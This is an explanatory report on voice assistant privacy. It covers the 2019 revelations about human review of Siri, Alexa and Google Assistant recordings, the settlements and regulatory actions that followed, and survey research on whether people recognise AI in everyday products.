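In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to Alexa recordings from homes and offices. They transcribed and annotated the recordings, then fed the results back into the software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Is Anyone Listening to You on Alexa?* (2019).

In July, the Flemish journalists published their findings on Google. A worker at one of its subcontractors had given them access to more than 1,000 recordings, including 153 in which nobody had said "Okay Google". Those 153 included bedroom conversations, family rows and professional phone calls. One reviewer had transcribed a recording of a woman in distress, and the journalists learned that there were no clear guidelines for such cases.

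These 153 accidental recordings are roughly 15 per cent of the leaked selection the journalists heard, but the proportion among all Google's recordings may be different. Background speech is difficult for software to analyse, so Google's system may have been especially likely to send it for review. Google confirmed that people reviewed recordings and that its devices sometimes mistook other sounds for the wake phrase. It also announced an investigation into the leak.

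Later that month, The Guardian published the account of an anonymous worker at an Apple subcontractor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quoted the worker as describing "countless" recordings of private discussions, including conversations between doctors and patients, business deals and sexual encounters. The worker also said that the recordings came with location, contact details and app data. Apple replied that reviewers heard only 1 per cent of activations, that the recordings lasted just a few seconds, and that it did not link them to users' Apple IDs. Both accounts of the data could be true, since a recording without an Apple ID can still come with a contact's name. Apple may have counted differently when it later gave a figure of less than 0.2 per cent.

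The companies' statements confirm that people listened to users' recordings. VRT NWS also showed that these included accidental recordings and that listeners could identify some of the speakers. There is much less public evidence for the worker's description of how often Siri picked up intimate moments, because no outsider has published a count from a random sample.

#### What the companies changed

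By 2 August, Apple and Google had suspended human review, as Xavier Harding (2019) reported in Fortune. A regulator in Hamburg had begun a procedure to stop Google from listening, according to VRT NWS's *VRT News probe*. Apple and Google apologised before resuming review under new rules. Google set out its rules in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*. In August, Amazon began letting Alexa users exclude their recordings from review.

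| Company | Storage of recordings after the changes | Human review after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Off by default, but Apple keeps computer-generated transcripts | Only if the user opts in, and only by Apple employees |
| Google | Off by default; for users who opt in, Google deletes most audio after a few months | Only if the user opts in; existing users had to confirm their choice again |
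| Amazon | On by default; from September 2019, users could choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months | On unless the user opts out |

Apple also promised to delete any recording that its reviewers found to be accidental. Google promised better filters to keep such recordings out of review and a setting to make its devices less sensitive.

The defaults matter more than the number of new settings, because many people never open the settings. A user who did nothing stayed out of audio review under Apple's and Google's rules but stayed in under Amazon's.

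### The advertising claim

Users who sued Apple over Siri also alleged that the company had used accidental recordings to target advertisements. Two of them said they had seen advertisements for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after talking about them near their Apple devices (Levine, *Apple $95 Million Siri Privacy Settlement*, 2026). Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* reports that another user saw an advertisement for a surgical procedure after discussing it with a doctor. The plaintiffs in the Google case made a similar accusation, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026).

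Apple says it has never used Siri data to build marketing profiles and has never sold it. Google denies wrongdoing.

The plaintiffs' experiences are weak evidence. Someone who talks about a pair of shoes may also have searched for them, and people tend to forget the many advertisements that match nothing they said. Coincidences are also bound to happen among so many users. About 85 million people were eligible to claim in the Siri case. If one in a million of them had such a coincidence each year, there would be about 85 cases annually.

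A better test would expose many phones to conversations about randomly assigned topics, with no related searches, and then compare the advertisements their users see. Neither lawsuit reached a trial, where the plaintiffs would have had to prove their claim. Levine also reports that in 2024 the judge penalised Apple for letting its automatic deletion of Siri data continue during the lawsuit. A jury would have been allowed to assume that the missing data would have hurt Apple's case. This makes the lack of proof from the lawsuit less reassuring, but the missing data doesn't prove that Apple used recordings for advertising.

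### What the courts and regulators did

#### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

The court's approval order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) defines the Siri settlement as covering owners of Siri devices in the United States whose private conversations Apple obtained through an unintended activation between September 2014 and December 2024. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures for Google, and Levine gives those for Siri claims and payments.

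| | Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $95 million | $68 million |
| Final approval order | 22 September 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Claims | About 2.19 million | About 1.49 million |
| Payments | About $8 per device, for up to five devices | An estimated $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for people in the privacy group |
| Company's position | Admitted no wrongdoing | Denies wrongdoing |

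The Siri payments began arriving on 23 January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *$95M Payout*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page about "Improve Siri", its opt-in audio programme, as explained in *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*.

Fewer than 3 per cent of eligible people claimed, but that figure doesn't show how common accidental recordings were. Claimants had to swear that Siri had activated by mistake during a private conversation, and many people would not have noticed or remembered this happening. Apple also did not have to confirm each claim.

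Google's settlement is better for people who bought a device than for those whose conversations were recorded. Earlier in the case, the judge had allowed buyers to sue as a group over broken promises and unfair competition, but had not allowed users to do so over accidental recordings or recordings that went to human reviewers. This weakened the users' bargaining position, although the lawsuit was largely about their privacy. Rijo reported on 19 October that nobody would receive money until the court entered a final judgment.

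In approving the settlements, both judges decided that the terms were fair, not that the companies had broken the law.

#### Children's recordings on Alexa

The US government's case against Amazon concerned how long the company kept recordings and whether it deleted them when asked. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), the US Department of Justice alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Because children speak differently from adults, their recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand them.

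The department also alleged that, until mid-2019, Amazon kept written transcripts after users or parents had asked it to delete the recordings. The text disappeared from the user's screen, so the deletion appeared complete. Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, and about half of them had no business need for it.

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million but neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). The company must delete children's personal information when their profiles have been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it. It may not use data it has deleted under the order to create or improve a model.

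The order lets Amazon keep using any model it built before the deletion. If a child's recording helped set a speech model's parameters in 2018, deleting it in 2023 does not change those parameters. To remove its influence reliably, Amazon would have to retrain the model without it. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that brought the case with the Justice Department, announced that Amazon could not use such data to train its algorithms. This is true of future training, but a parent could easily think Amazon would also undo past training.

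#### The French inquiry

In France, the human rights group LDH filed a complaint with the Paris prosecutor on 13 February 2025, according to its *Violation massive de données personnelles sensibles par Siri, l’assistant vocal d’Apple* (2025). The member of parliament Philippe Latombe writes in *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple* that the alleged offences include invasion of privacy and unlawful data processing.

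The complaint relies on testimony from Thomas Le Bonniec, who reviewed thousands of Siri recordings for an Apple subcontractor in Ireland in 2019. The prosecutor's office confirmed an investigation on 6 October 2025 and passed it to the police cybercrime office (Gizmochina, 2025). Le Bonniec wants investigators to establish how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it stores them, according to SC Media. Those answers would be more informative than either US settlement, but the prosecutor does not appear to have announced any findings yet.

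### What the companies do with user data now

In 2026, Apple stated that it does not use its users' "private personal data or user interactions" to train its foundation models. It lists its sources as public information, licensed or purchased data, open-source data, dedicated studies and synthetic data. The design of Private Cloud Compute supports this statement for requests sent there, because the system is designed to keep no copy that could be used for training. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the statement without access to the training data.

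The statement also covers only foundation models, whereas an assistant needs smaller models too, such as the wake-phrase detector. Public information can include things that people have posted about themselves. Apple's privacy notice of July 2026 still allows it to store transcripts of Siri interactions and review some of them, and users can still choose to share audio.

Reports differ on who may hear that audio. Apple promised in 2019 that only its own employees would listen. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported during the French inquiry that Apple keeps some samples for up to two years and that external contractors may review them. This second-hand account may describe the earlier arrangement. Apple could settle the matter by stating who reviews recordings today.

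Google's September 2019 rules let it use audio samples from people who opt in, both to improve the assistant and for human review. Google wrote these rules for the old Assistant, so they are not a reliable guide to Gemini for Home. Amazon must publish why it keeps Alexa recordings and how users can delete them, and customers can still choose "Don't save recordings".

Relying on volunteers protects the privacy of everyone else, but it can mislead a builder about how well the assistant works. Suppose two equally large groups of users have error rates of 4 and 12 per cent, so the true average is 8 per cent. If 30 per cent of the first group share their recordings but only 10 per cent of the second do, the recordings show an average of 6 per cent. A builder who knows which group each recording comes from can correct this by giving the second group's recordings three times as much weight. But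 the builder then needs to know something about the speakers, such as their accent or age, which is the kind of information that removing identifiers is meant to protect.

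## Measuring whether people notice the AI

Letting people choose whether to share recordings only helps those who know that the assistant makes them, and some users may not even know that the product contains AI. Large surveys have mostly measured this basic awareness, because a questionnaire can test it in a few seconds. Testing whether people understand how the assistant works takes more questions, and the right answers depend on the device and its settings.

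### Three methods

Researchers can ask people whether they have used AI in the past week and, separately, which products they have used from a list of products that contain AI. Someone who ticks "Siri" but says they haven't used AI counts as unaware. This survey method works with thousands of people, but it doesn't show why the answers conflict. The person may not know that Siri uses AI, may have forgotten about it, or may mean something else by "AI".

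In a quiz, researchers ask people directly which products use AI. People don't have to remember their week, but they can guess. The question also makes them think about something they may never have considered, so a quiz measures whether people recognise AI when prompted, even if they never notice it in daily life.

In an interview, people explain in their own words what happens after they say "Hey Siri". This can uncover mistaken beliefs that nobody would have thought to put in a quiz. With 17 participants, a belief held by one user in ten has an 83 per cent chance of coming up at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁷). But interviews are a poor way to measure how common a belief is. If 8 of the 17 hold it, the true share among all users could be from about 23 to 71 per cent.

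### The 64 per cent figure

The best-known figure comes from a survey by the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that backs new technology products. Gallup questioned 3,975 US adults online between 26 November and 4 December 2024. It asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week and, separately, which common products they had used. *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (Axios, 2025) lists the six types of product: navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media.

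According to Gallup's press release (2025), 36 per cent of Americans said they had used an AI-enabled product, while 99 per cent had used at least one of the six types. This means 64 per cent did not report using AI. Axios reported that nearly two thirds did not realise they were using such products, but Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025) reverses the figure, stating that 64 per cent reported using them.

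The margin of error is at most 2.6 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. It is less clear that all these people were "unaware", as Gallup puts it, because to answer correctly they had to think back over a week of using their phones and decide which apps counted as AI.

The type of AI people think of first probably affects their answer. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which type of AI came to mind first. Chatbots were named by 29 per cent, robots and science fiction by 8 per cent, and virtual assistants by only 2 per cent, although 35 per cent had a smart speaker. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT when asked about AI may answer "no" and still readily agree that Siri uses AI.

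### Which products people recognise

Most people in the Gallup survey recognised that assistants like Siri and Alexa use AI, according to *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025). Fewer recognised it in weather apps, maps and streaming services. Neither Jones nor Gallup's press release gives percentages for individual products, so "most" could mean 55 per cent or 90 per cent.

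Other surveys suggest that a modest majority of people know virtual assistants use AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries whether social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI. Fewer than 40 per cent were unaware that virtual assistants do, compared with 47 per cent for social media, although 90 per cent used social media. In the United States, Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans View AI Tools*, found that about 6 in 10 adults considered chatbots, virtual assistants and conversational robots to be examples of AI. That survey was conducted in November 2023, so the share may have changed since.

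A rough calculation also suggests that a sizeable minority don't think of their assistant as AI, at least when nobody mentions it. In a June 2025 poll reported in Gallup's *AI*, 45 per cent of US adults said they used voice recognition or virtual assistants at least weekly. If the share was the same in late 2024, when only 36 per cent reported using any AI product, at least 9 of every 45 assistant users, or one in five, did not report using AI. The share would be higher if some of the 36 per cent used only chatbots. The two polls were six months apart and their questions were worded differently, so this is only an estimate.

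The claim that users don't notice the AI is therefore too broad. It fits weather apps and social media feeds much better than it fits Siri, which most people recognise as AI when asked. For voice assistants, it matters more whether people know what the device does with their speech and notice when it starts listening.

### Pew's quiz and who did well in it

The most careful quiz is now four years old. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports how 11,004 US adults answered six multiple-choice questions in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. Each question had one correct answer, three incorrect ones and a "not sure" option. In one question, the correct answer was fitness trackers, and the incorrect ones were thermometers, home COVID-19 tests and pulse oximeters (devices that measure oxygen in the blood).

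Some people must have guessed correctly. If a share k of people know the answer and everyone else picks one of the four products at random, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. Rearranging this gives

k = (share correct − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

| Use of AI | Correct answers | Share who knew, if everyone else guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% | 57% |
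| Customer service chatbots | 65% | 53% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% | 52% |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62% | 49% |
| Personalised music playlists | 57% | 43% |
| Email services that sort out spam | 51% | 35% |

Many people chose "not sure" instead of guessing, so the true shares are probably between the two columns. They could be lower if people guessed well by ruling out less likely products. Someone who had never thought about AI in a fitness tracker could still work out that it was a better answer than a thermometer.

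30 per cent of people got all six questions right, while 31 per cent got two or fewer. If knowing one answer had nothing to do with knowing another, 5 per cent would have got all six (0.68 × 0.65 × 0.64 × 0.62 × 0.57 × 0.51). Awareness is therefore concentrated in certain people. The average score was 3.7 out of 6, but one large group recognised AI almost everywhere and another hardly recognised it at all.

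Scores varied widely with education and income. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53 per cent answered all six questions correctly, compared with only 14 per cent of those with no education beyond high school. So did 52 per cent of people with high incomes and 15 per cent of those with low incomes. Among people who went online once a day or less, only 6 per cent got everything right. Age also mattered, with 75 per cent of adults under 30 recognising AI in customer service chatbots, compared with 45 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

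The gap between men (38 per cent) and women (23 per cent) is harder to interpret, because women chose "not sure" more often on every question. Suppose 60 per cent of each group know an answer. If the rest of one group guess, and a quarter of them guess correctly, while the rest of the other group choose "not sure", the first group gets 70 per cent right and the second 60, even though both are equally aware.

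The quiz didn't ask about Siri or Alexa, so it can't show how many people recognised AI in voice assistants at the time.

### How the definition of AI creates a gap

Researchers who compare AI use with product use must first decide which products contain AI. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, everyone knows exactly how their apps work and uses "AI" to mean software that can hold a conversation. If 40 of them used a chatbot or voice assistant in the past week, 40 would truthfully say they used AI.

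| What the researchers count as AI | People who used it | People who say they used AI | Apparently unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and voice assistants | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| The above and personalised recommendations | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| The above, maps and weather apps | 99 | 40 | 59 |

The number of people counted as "unaware" rises from 0 to 59, although nobody's knowledge has changed. These people use the word "AI" differently from the researchers.

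The real surveys can have the same problem. The Gallup–Telescope survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", as quoted by Tech Brew. Whether a weather app fits this definition is debatable. Some forecasts come from trained models and others from conventional simulations of the atmosphere, so a person who answers "no" may be right about their own app. Gallup's Ellyn Maese told Axios that there was a lot of confusion about what is just a computer program and what is truly AI. But experts also disagree about where to draw this line, so people who disagree with the survey aren't always wrong.

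Gallup used an even broader definition in 2017, when it counted any technology that can perform a task as humans do, according to New Straits Times (2018). Gallup ran that survey by post with Northeastern University and found that 85 per cent of 3,297 US adults used at least one of six products. Navigation apps were the most common at 84 per cent, while 47 per cent used an assistant on their phone and 22 per cent had one at home. The whole increase from 85 per cent in 2017 to 99 per cent in 2024 could be due to changes in the list of products rather than the spread of AI. The earlier list included ride-sharing apps and smart home devices, while the later one had weather apps, shopping websites and social media. Gallup's article on the 2017 survey reports which products people used and what they thought of AI's impact, but not whether they knew that the products contained AI, so it can't show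 whether awareness has improved.

Companies may prefer a broad definition of AI because it makes their AI look popular and useful. In a study described by PhoneArena, Samsung counted autocorrect and automatic screen brightness among the AI features people use without realising it, though adjusting the brightness can require only a light sensor and a rule. The list also included voice assistants, at 26 per cent, but this may be the share of people who use one rather than the share who don't know that it contains AI.

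Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, instead uses a narrower definition, telling people at the start of its polls that "AI service" means generative AI products such as ChatGPT and Claude. This makes the answers clearer but excludes much of what a voice assistant does, including detecting the wake phrase. When Gallup asked about specific kinds of AI in its June 2025 poll, 65 per cent of adults said they used personalised content at least weekly, and fewer than a third said the same of generative AI. Depending on the definition, a survey can therefore find that fewer than a third of Americans use AI regularly or that nearly all of them do.

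Social media companies use trained models to choose what appears in people's feeds, which is AI by almost any technical definition. Nearly half of respondents don't know that social media uses AI, even though the question names it. Many of them are probably unaware that AI is involved, so differing definitions don't explain the whole result.

#### How to improve the questions

Surveys should ask about each product by name and include some products that don't use AI. All three technologies in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues use AI, so someone who thinks every digital product uses AI would appear perfectly aware.

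Suppose a survey lists ten products with AI and ten without. One person says "AI" for nine of the products with AI and eight of those without. Another says "AI" for six of the products with AI and one of those without. Counting only the products with AI, the first person scores 90 per cent and the second 60. Subtracting the rate of false alarms, which are products without AI that the person said had it, takes 80 points from the first score and 10 from the second. That leaves 10 points for the first person and 50 for the second, who is much better at telling the products apart.

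Researchers also need to know which version of a product people used, since an old iPhone and a new one can both have an assistant called Siri. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage (March 2026)* (2026) dealt with a similar problem. Companies such as Google and Microsoft build AI into services that people already use, so respondents who selected one of these AI products got a follow-up question about how they had accessed it. A survey about Siri could ask for the phone model and then whether the person had used the feature that contains the new AI.

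### Whether awareness is rising

Since 2022, Pew has regularly asked Americans how often they think they interact with AI.

| Date of survey | At least several times a day | Less than several times a week |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 27% | 44% |
| February 2024 | 22% | 50% |
| August 2024 | 27% | 43% |
| June 2025 | 31% | 38% |
| February 2026 | 36% | 34% |

The recent rise could mean that people use AI more, recognise it more often, or both. People are unlikely to have had less contact with AI in early 2024, when the figure dropped, than in late 2022, before most of them had tried a chatbot. Their answers must also depend on something else, such as what they think of as AI when they hear the question.

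The 2022 quiz gave a similar result. Among people who answered all six questions correctly, 44 per cent said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12 per cent of those who got two or fewer right. Kennedy and colleagues also found that people who were online more did better in the quiz, so some of this difference probably reflects how often people actually use AI. But people who don't know that a spam filter uses AI won't count it when they report how often they interact with AI.

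People also feel better informed. In a June 2026 survey of 3,152 US adults, reported in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68 per cent called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. These figures measure confidence, and a person can write good chatbot prompts every day and still not know that AI picks the posts in their social media feed.

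Evidence from other countries suggests that the two kinds of knowledge don't necessarily grow together. Gillespie and colleagues compared results from 2022 and 2024 in the countries they surveyed both times. The share of people unaware that social media uses AI was 44 per cent in 2022 and 46 per cent in 2024, although far more people had started using chatbots by then. Self-rated knowledge also stayed the same overall, with large increases in only a few countries, such as Brazil and Estonia.

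Across the three technologies, 70 per cent of people in emerging economies knew that the technologies used AI, compared with 61 per cent in advanced economies. People in emerging economies also used the technologies more, and more of them had some training in AI. But every product on the list used AI, so part of the difference could be because people in emerging economies were more willing to answer "yes".

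#### Comparing answers with behaviour

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people encounter. In *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of browsing data and found that about six in ten participants had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. When Gottfried and colleagues surveyed people a year later, 60 per cent said they read such summaries, 30 per cent said they didn't, and 10 per cent weren't sure.

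The matching figures don't show that everyone who gets a summary notices it. If 60 of 100 people get a summary and 60 say they read them, the two groups could be identical or have as few as 20 people in common. To count the people who don't notice, researchers would need browsing data and survey answers from the same people. For a voice assistant, they would compare each person's survey answers with the request history in that person's account.

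### What owners believe a speaker hears and keeps

Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google smart speakers for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*. Participants installed a browser extension that fetched random recordings from their own accounts, so they answered questions about things they had actually said.

Almost half of the owners did not know that the company was storing their recordings permanently and that they could review them. Only about a quarter had ever looked at their recordings, and very few had deleted any. With 116 people, the margin of error for "almost half" is about 9 percentage points. People who let researchers fetch recordings from their speaker are probably more comfortable with technology and less worried about privacy than most, so the results may not apply to all owners.

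These owners almost certainly knew that their device listens for commands, but many did not know how it works. A survey with only a question about whether smart speakers use AI would not have revealed this.

Interviews give a better idea of the beliefs behind such answers. Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, asked 17 smart speaker users to keep a diary, then interviewed them and 17 non-users. The users had few privacy concerns and rarely used the speakers' privacy controls, but the reasons they gave for not worrying often showed an incomplete understanding of the risks. The non-users either saw little point in a smart speaker or didn't trust the companies that made them. If people who distrust the companies tend not to buy a speaker, a survey of owners will miss many of the most worried people.

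Users can also be wrong about who receives their data. Abdi, Ramokapane and Such (2019), in *More than Smart Speakers*, interviewed users about four kinds of task, including shopping and controlling other home devices. The users had different ideas about where the assistant stored and processed their data. Many thought only of their own household and the company that made the assistant, even when they used skills from outside developers.

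Experience doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. Major, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, surveyed 237 people and found that they often mistook outside developers' skills for Alexa's own functions. Those who used Alexa more often were more likely to make this mistake. Frequent users know what to say to get a result, but they hear the same voice whichever company's software handles the request.

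All four studies predate Alexa+ and the rebuilt Siri, and the surveys and interviews by Malkin's, Lau's and Abdi's groups took place before or around the time the companies changed their rules on human review in 2019. Their percentages may no longer hold, and some beliefs that were wrong then may be right now. For example, an owner who thought in 2018 that Google kept no recordings by default was mistaken, but the same belief could be correct now that Google has made storage opt-in.

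This makes it difficult to write a quiz about how the assistant operates. "Does the company keep your recordings?" has different correct answers for two Echo owners if only one of them has chosen "Don't save recordings". Researchers have to check each person's settings before marking the answer, or ask people to predict what they will find in their account and then have them look.

### The belief that phones listen in order to choose advertisements

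Many people make the opposite mistake and believe their devices record more than the evidence shows. In a 2019 telephone survey by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, 43 per cent of smartphone owners believed their phone was recording their conversations without permission. Some of them may not have held the more specific belief that these recordings help companies choose advertisements.

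In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) looked for this kind of recording in 17,260 Android apps. They examined the apps' code, ran many of the apps automatically and checked what those apps sent over the internet. They found no app that secretly turned on the microphone and sent out sound, but some apps sent screenshots or video of the screen to outside companies, in some cases without telling the user.

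The study is good evidence against widespread secret recording by apps at the time, but doesn't rule it out. An app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only a few keywords could have escaped detection. The study also didn't test whether Apple or Google used accidental recordings for advertising, as the users who sued them alleged.

A survey can also make a correct belief look mistaken. If researchers ask "Is your phone always listening?", someone with "Hey Siri" turned on could reasonably say yes, because the detector checks the microphone's sound all day. Someone else could say no, because the phone discards that sound unless it detects the wake phrase. A third person might say yes because Siri once interrupted a private conversation. Researchers could distinguish these beliefs by asking separately whether the phone checks for a wake phrase, whether it ever starts recording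 by mistake, whether the company keeps what it records, whether employees may hear it, and whether it affects the ads the user sees.

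## Why the AI drops out of sight

People recognise the AI in Siri more often than the AI in a spam filter or a weather app. At least five explanations are possible, and they can all be partly true. Each leads to a prediction we can compare with the evidence.

| Possible explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Much of the AI has no interface | People miss models that work in the background and recognise those that talk |
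| Designers want people to overlook it | Companies show off the assistant but hide its parts |
| People stop using the word "AI" for tasks that computers have mastered | As a product becomes common, fewer people call it AI |
| People get used to products that work | Regular users pay little attention until something fails |
| "AI" has come to mean chatbots | Since late 2022, people think of chatbots first and are less likely to call other products AI |

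### Models that work in the background

A phone contains many models that its owner never interacts with directly. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, searched a device running iOS 26.1 and found 320 model files. They sorted the files into 53 named groups, plus one group of 54 files that they did not link to any function. The table shows some of the named groups.

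| Group | Model files |
|---|---|
| Voice services, such as speech synthesis | 32 |
| Ranking Spotlight search results | 27 |
| Power management, including battery charging | 22 |
| Sound analysis | 17 |
| Text recognition | 15 |
| Suggesting people to contact | 10 |
| Health | 8 |
| Filtering text messages | 6 |
| Sorting email | 6 |
| Siri inference (running Siri's trained models) | 6 |
| Analysing photos and videos | 4 |

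The groups for voice services and Siri inference contain 38 files, or 12 per cent of the total. Most of the others do work that involves no conversation. Charging models, for example, predict when the phone should finish charging, but the owner doesn't ask for this prediction and never sees it. In the message filter, one model identifies promotional texts, and another sorts the remaining messages into orders, reminders, finance and everything else. At most, the owner sees a message in one list instead of another.

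Agyemang and colleagues also found that iOS 12, released in 2018, already had at least five such models, including one that detects whether a watch is on someone's wrist.

#### How the researchers counted

The test device was a virtual iPhone, a program that imitates a phone on another computer. The researchers removed the usual restrictions so they could read its system folders. They searched for models in Core ML, Apple's format for running models on its devices, both in these folders and in the storage for downloaded content. They counted each model file once. A broader count, which included loose data files and duplicates, gave 463 for the same device.

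Model files and features do not correspond one to one. One synthetic voice can need several networks, and the voice group includes files for four combinations of language and region. The message filter has separate models for Brazil, India and the United States. The researchers found 14 copies of Siri's wake-phrase network, in two variants, in the installation image for iOS 26.1. Conversely, several apps may share one text-recognition model.

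A real phone may also have downloaded a different set of models than the virtual phone did, and a search for Core ML files misses models in other formats. The inventory predates the rebuilt Siri, which came with iOS 27. It is good evidence that a phone has many background models, but it doesn't show that an iPhone has 320 AI features.

The lack of an interface helps explain why spam filtering got the fewest correct answers in Pew's 2022 quiz. It can't be the whole explanation, because fitness trackers got the most correct answers, and people don't talk to those either. It also doesn't explain why anyone would overlook the AI in Siri, which answers out loud, though it applies to parts of Siri such as the wake-phrase detector.

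### Designing computers to be overlooked

Some designers have wanted computers to go unnoticed. Mark Weiser, who worked at the research centre PARC in California, made the best-known argument for this in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991). He thought personal computers took too much attention and required people to learn jargon unrelated to their work. He proposed "ubiquitous computing", in which every room would have hundreds of small, connected computers that people would use without thinking about them.

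Weiser compared this to writing. Someone who glances at a street sign takes in the name without consciously reading it, and can then concentrate on where to go. He also imagined a woman called Sal, whose alarm clock detects that she is about to wake and says "coffee?" She mumbles "yes". The clock is a very limited voice assistant that recognizes only the words "yes" and "no".

Weiser's argument combines two kinds of invisibility. People stop noticing a skill such as reading once they have learned it well, but they can still look at the individual letters on a street sign if they want to. A computer inside a light switch is physically hidden, and its user may have no way to examine it. Weiser's point about psychology supports only the first kind. The second results from a designer's decision, as with the charging models on an iPhone.

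Weiser also thought his system would not need a revolution in artificial intelligence. Many of his devices would act on simple facts, such as which room a person was in. A modern assistant has to guess what someone said and meant, so it can be wrong even when all its equipment works, which weakens Weiser's case for hiding computers.

Apple has expressed a similar aim. Its article on the original "Hey Siri" detector explains the neural networks in detail, then ends with the hope that for users it "just works!" Apple hides the boundaries between the stages, but not Siri itself, which has a name, a voice and a prominent place in its advertising. This fits the evidence that most people recognise an assistant as AI but many know little about what happens to their recordings. The design may not have caused this gap, because few people would study the stages of a speech system even if Apple displayed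 them.

### How solved problems lose the name

According to a popular theory called the AI effect, people stop calling a task AI once computers can do it well. Writers often quote John McCarthy, who helped found the field and gave it its name, as saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

The evidence that McCarthy made this remark is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Quote*, a message to a mailing list about American English, Garson O'Toole (2024) traced it through three well-known books on AI, all of which relied on a 2012 article. The earliest source he found was *John McCarthy*, an obituary by the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer from October 2011, just after McCarthy's death. Meyer had taken a course from McCarthy at Stanford and reports hearing the remark himself, so McCarthy probably did say something like it.

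The idea is much older than the quotation, as O'Toole's chronology shows.

| Earliest date found | Wording | Who said it |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | AI is a label for computing problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly" | Bertram Raphael, according to Donald Michie |
| 1979 | "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Larry Tesler, according to Douglas Hofstadter |
| 1982 | "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" | Anonymous |
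| 1984 | "If it works, it isn't AI" | Anonymous |
| 2011 | "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" | John McCarthy, according to Bertrand Meyer |

Larry Tesler objected to the version in the table. In *CV*, a page about his own sayings, he writes that his actual words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His point was about human pride. Many people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so they decide that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. McCarthy's claim is different because it concerns what people call a technology. Someone could deny that Siri is intelligent and still agree that it contains AI.

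Some tasks once called AI have lost the label. Meyer writes that garbage collection, in which a program automatically frees memory it no longer needs, was once advanced AI and is now just an algorithm that keeps a smartphone from freezing. O'Toole cites programs that do symbolic algebra and calculus, which researchers moved from AI to the study of algorithms once they had made enough progress.

Companies also had a commercial reason to avoid the term. In the late 1980s, after many AI projects had disappointed investors, calling a product "artificial intelligence" seemed sure to make it fail, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal (2006). The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term was a marketing device from the start, because McCarthy and his colleagues needed a single name for varied problems in a funding request. The incentive has since reversed. Apple's article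 on the wake-phrase detector mentions "a very small speech recognizer" and a deep neural network but not AI, whereas the company now calls the whole assistant Siri AI.

#### Whether the public does the same

Most of these sayings come from people who worked on AI and felt they got too little credit, so they are weak evidence of how the public uses the term. Better evidence comes from a survey of Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's *General attitudes toward AI* (2019). Each respondent was randomly assigned one term (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and ticked which of ten technologies they thought used it.

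When asked about AI, 63 per cent of respondents ticked virtual assistants, 64 per cent social robots and 56 per cent driverless cars. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. The researchers consider the AI effect a possible reason, since people use these services all the time. They also suggest a lack of knowledge or attention.

Inattention clearly affected the answers. Among people asked about robotics, only 68 per cent ticked industrial robots, even though the name includes the word "robots". The figure of 63 per cent for virtual assistants is high by comparison, and some of the people who didn't tick them were probably hurrying through the survey.

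The pattern fits the AI effect only in part. As the theory predicts, people were more likely to see AI in driverless cars, which were rare, than in search engines, which were everywhere. But virtual assistants were also common, and most people still called them AI. People may have picked the machines that talk or move by themselves. The name of the object also seems to affect the answer, since 55 per cent called smart speakers AI, 8 points less than for virtual assistants, although the assistant is what makes the speaker "smart".

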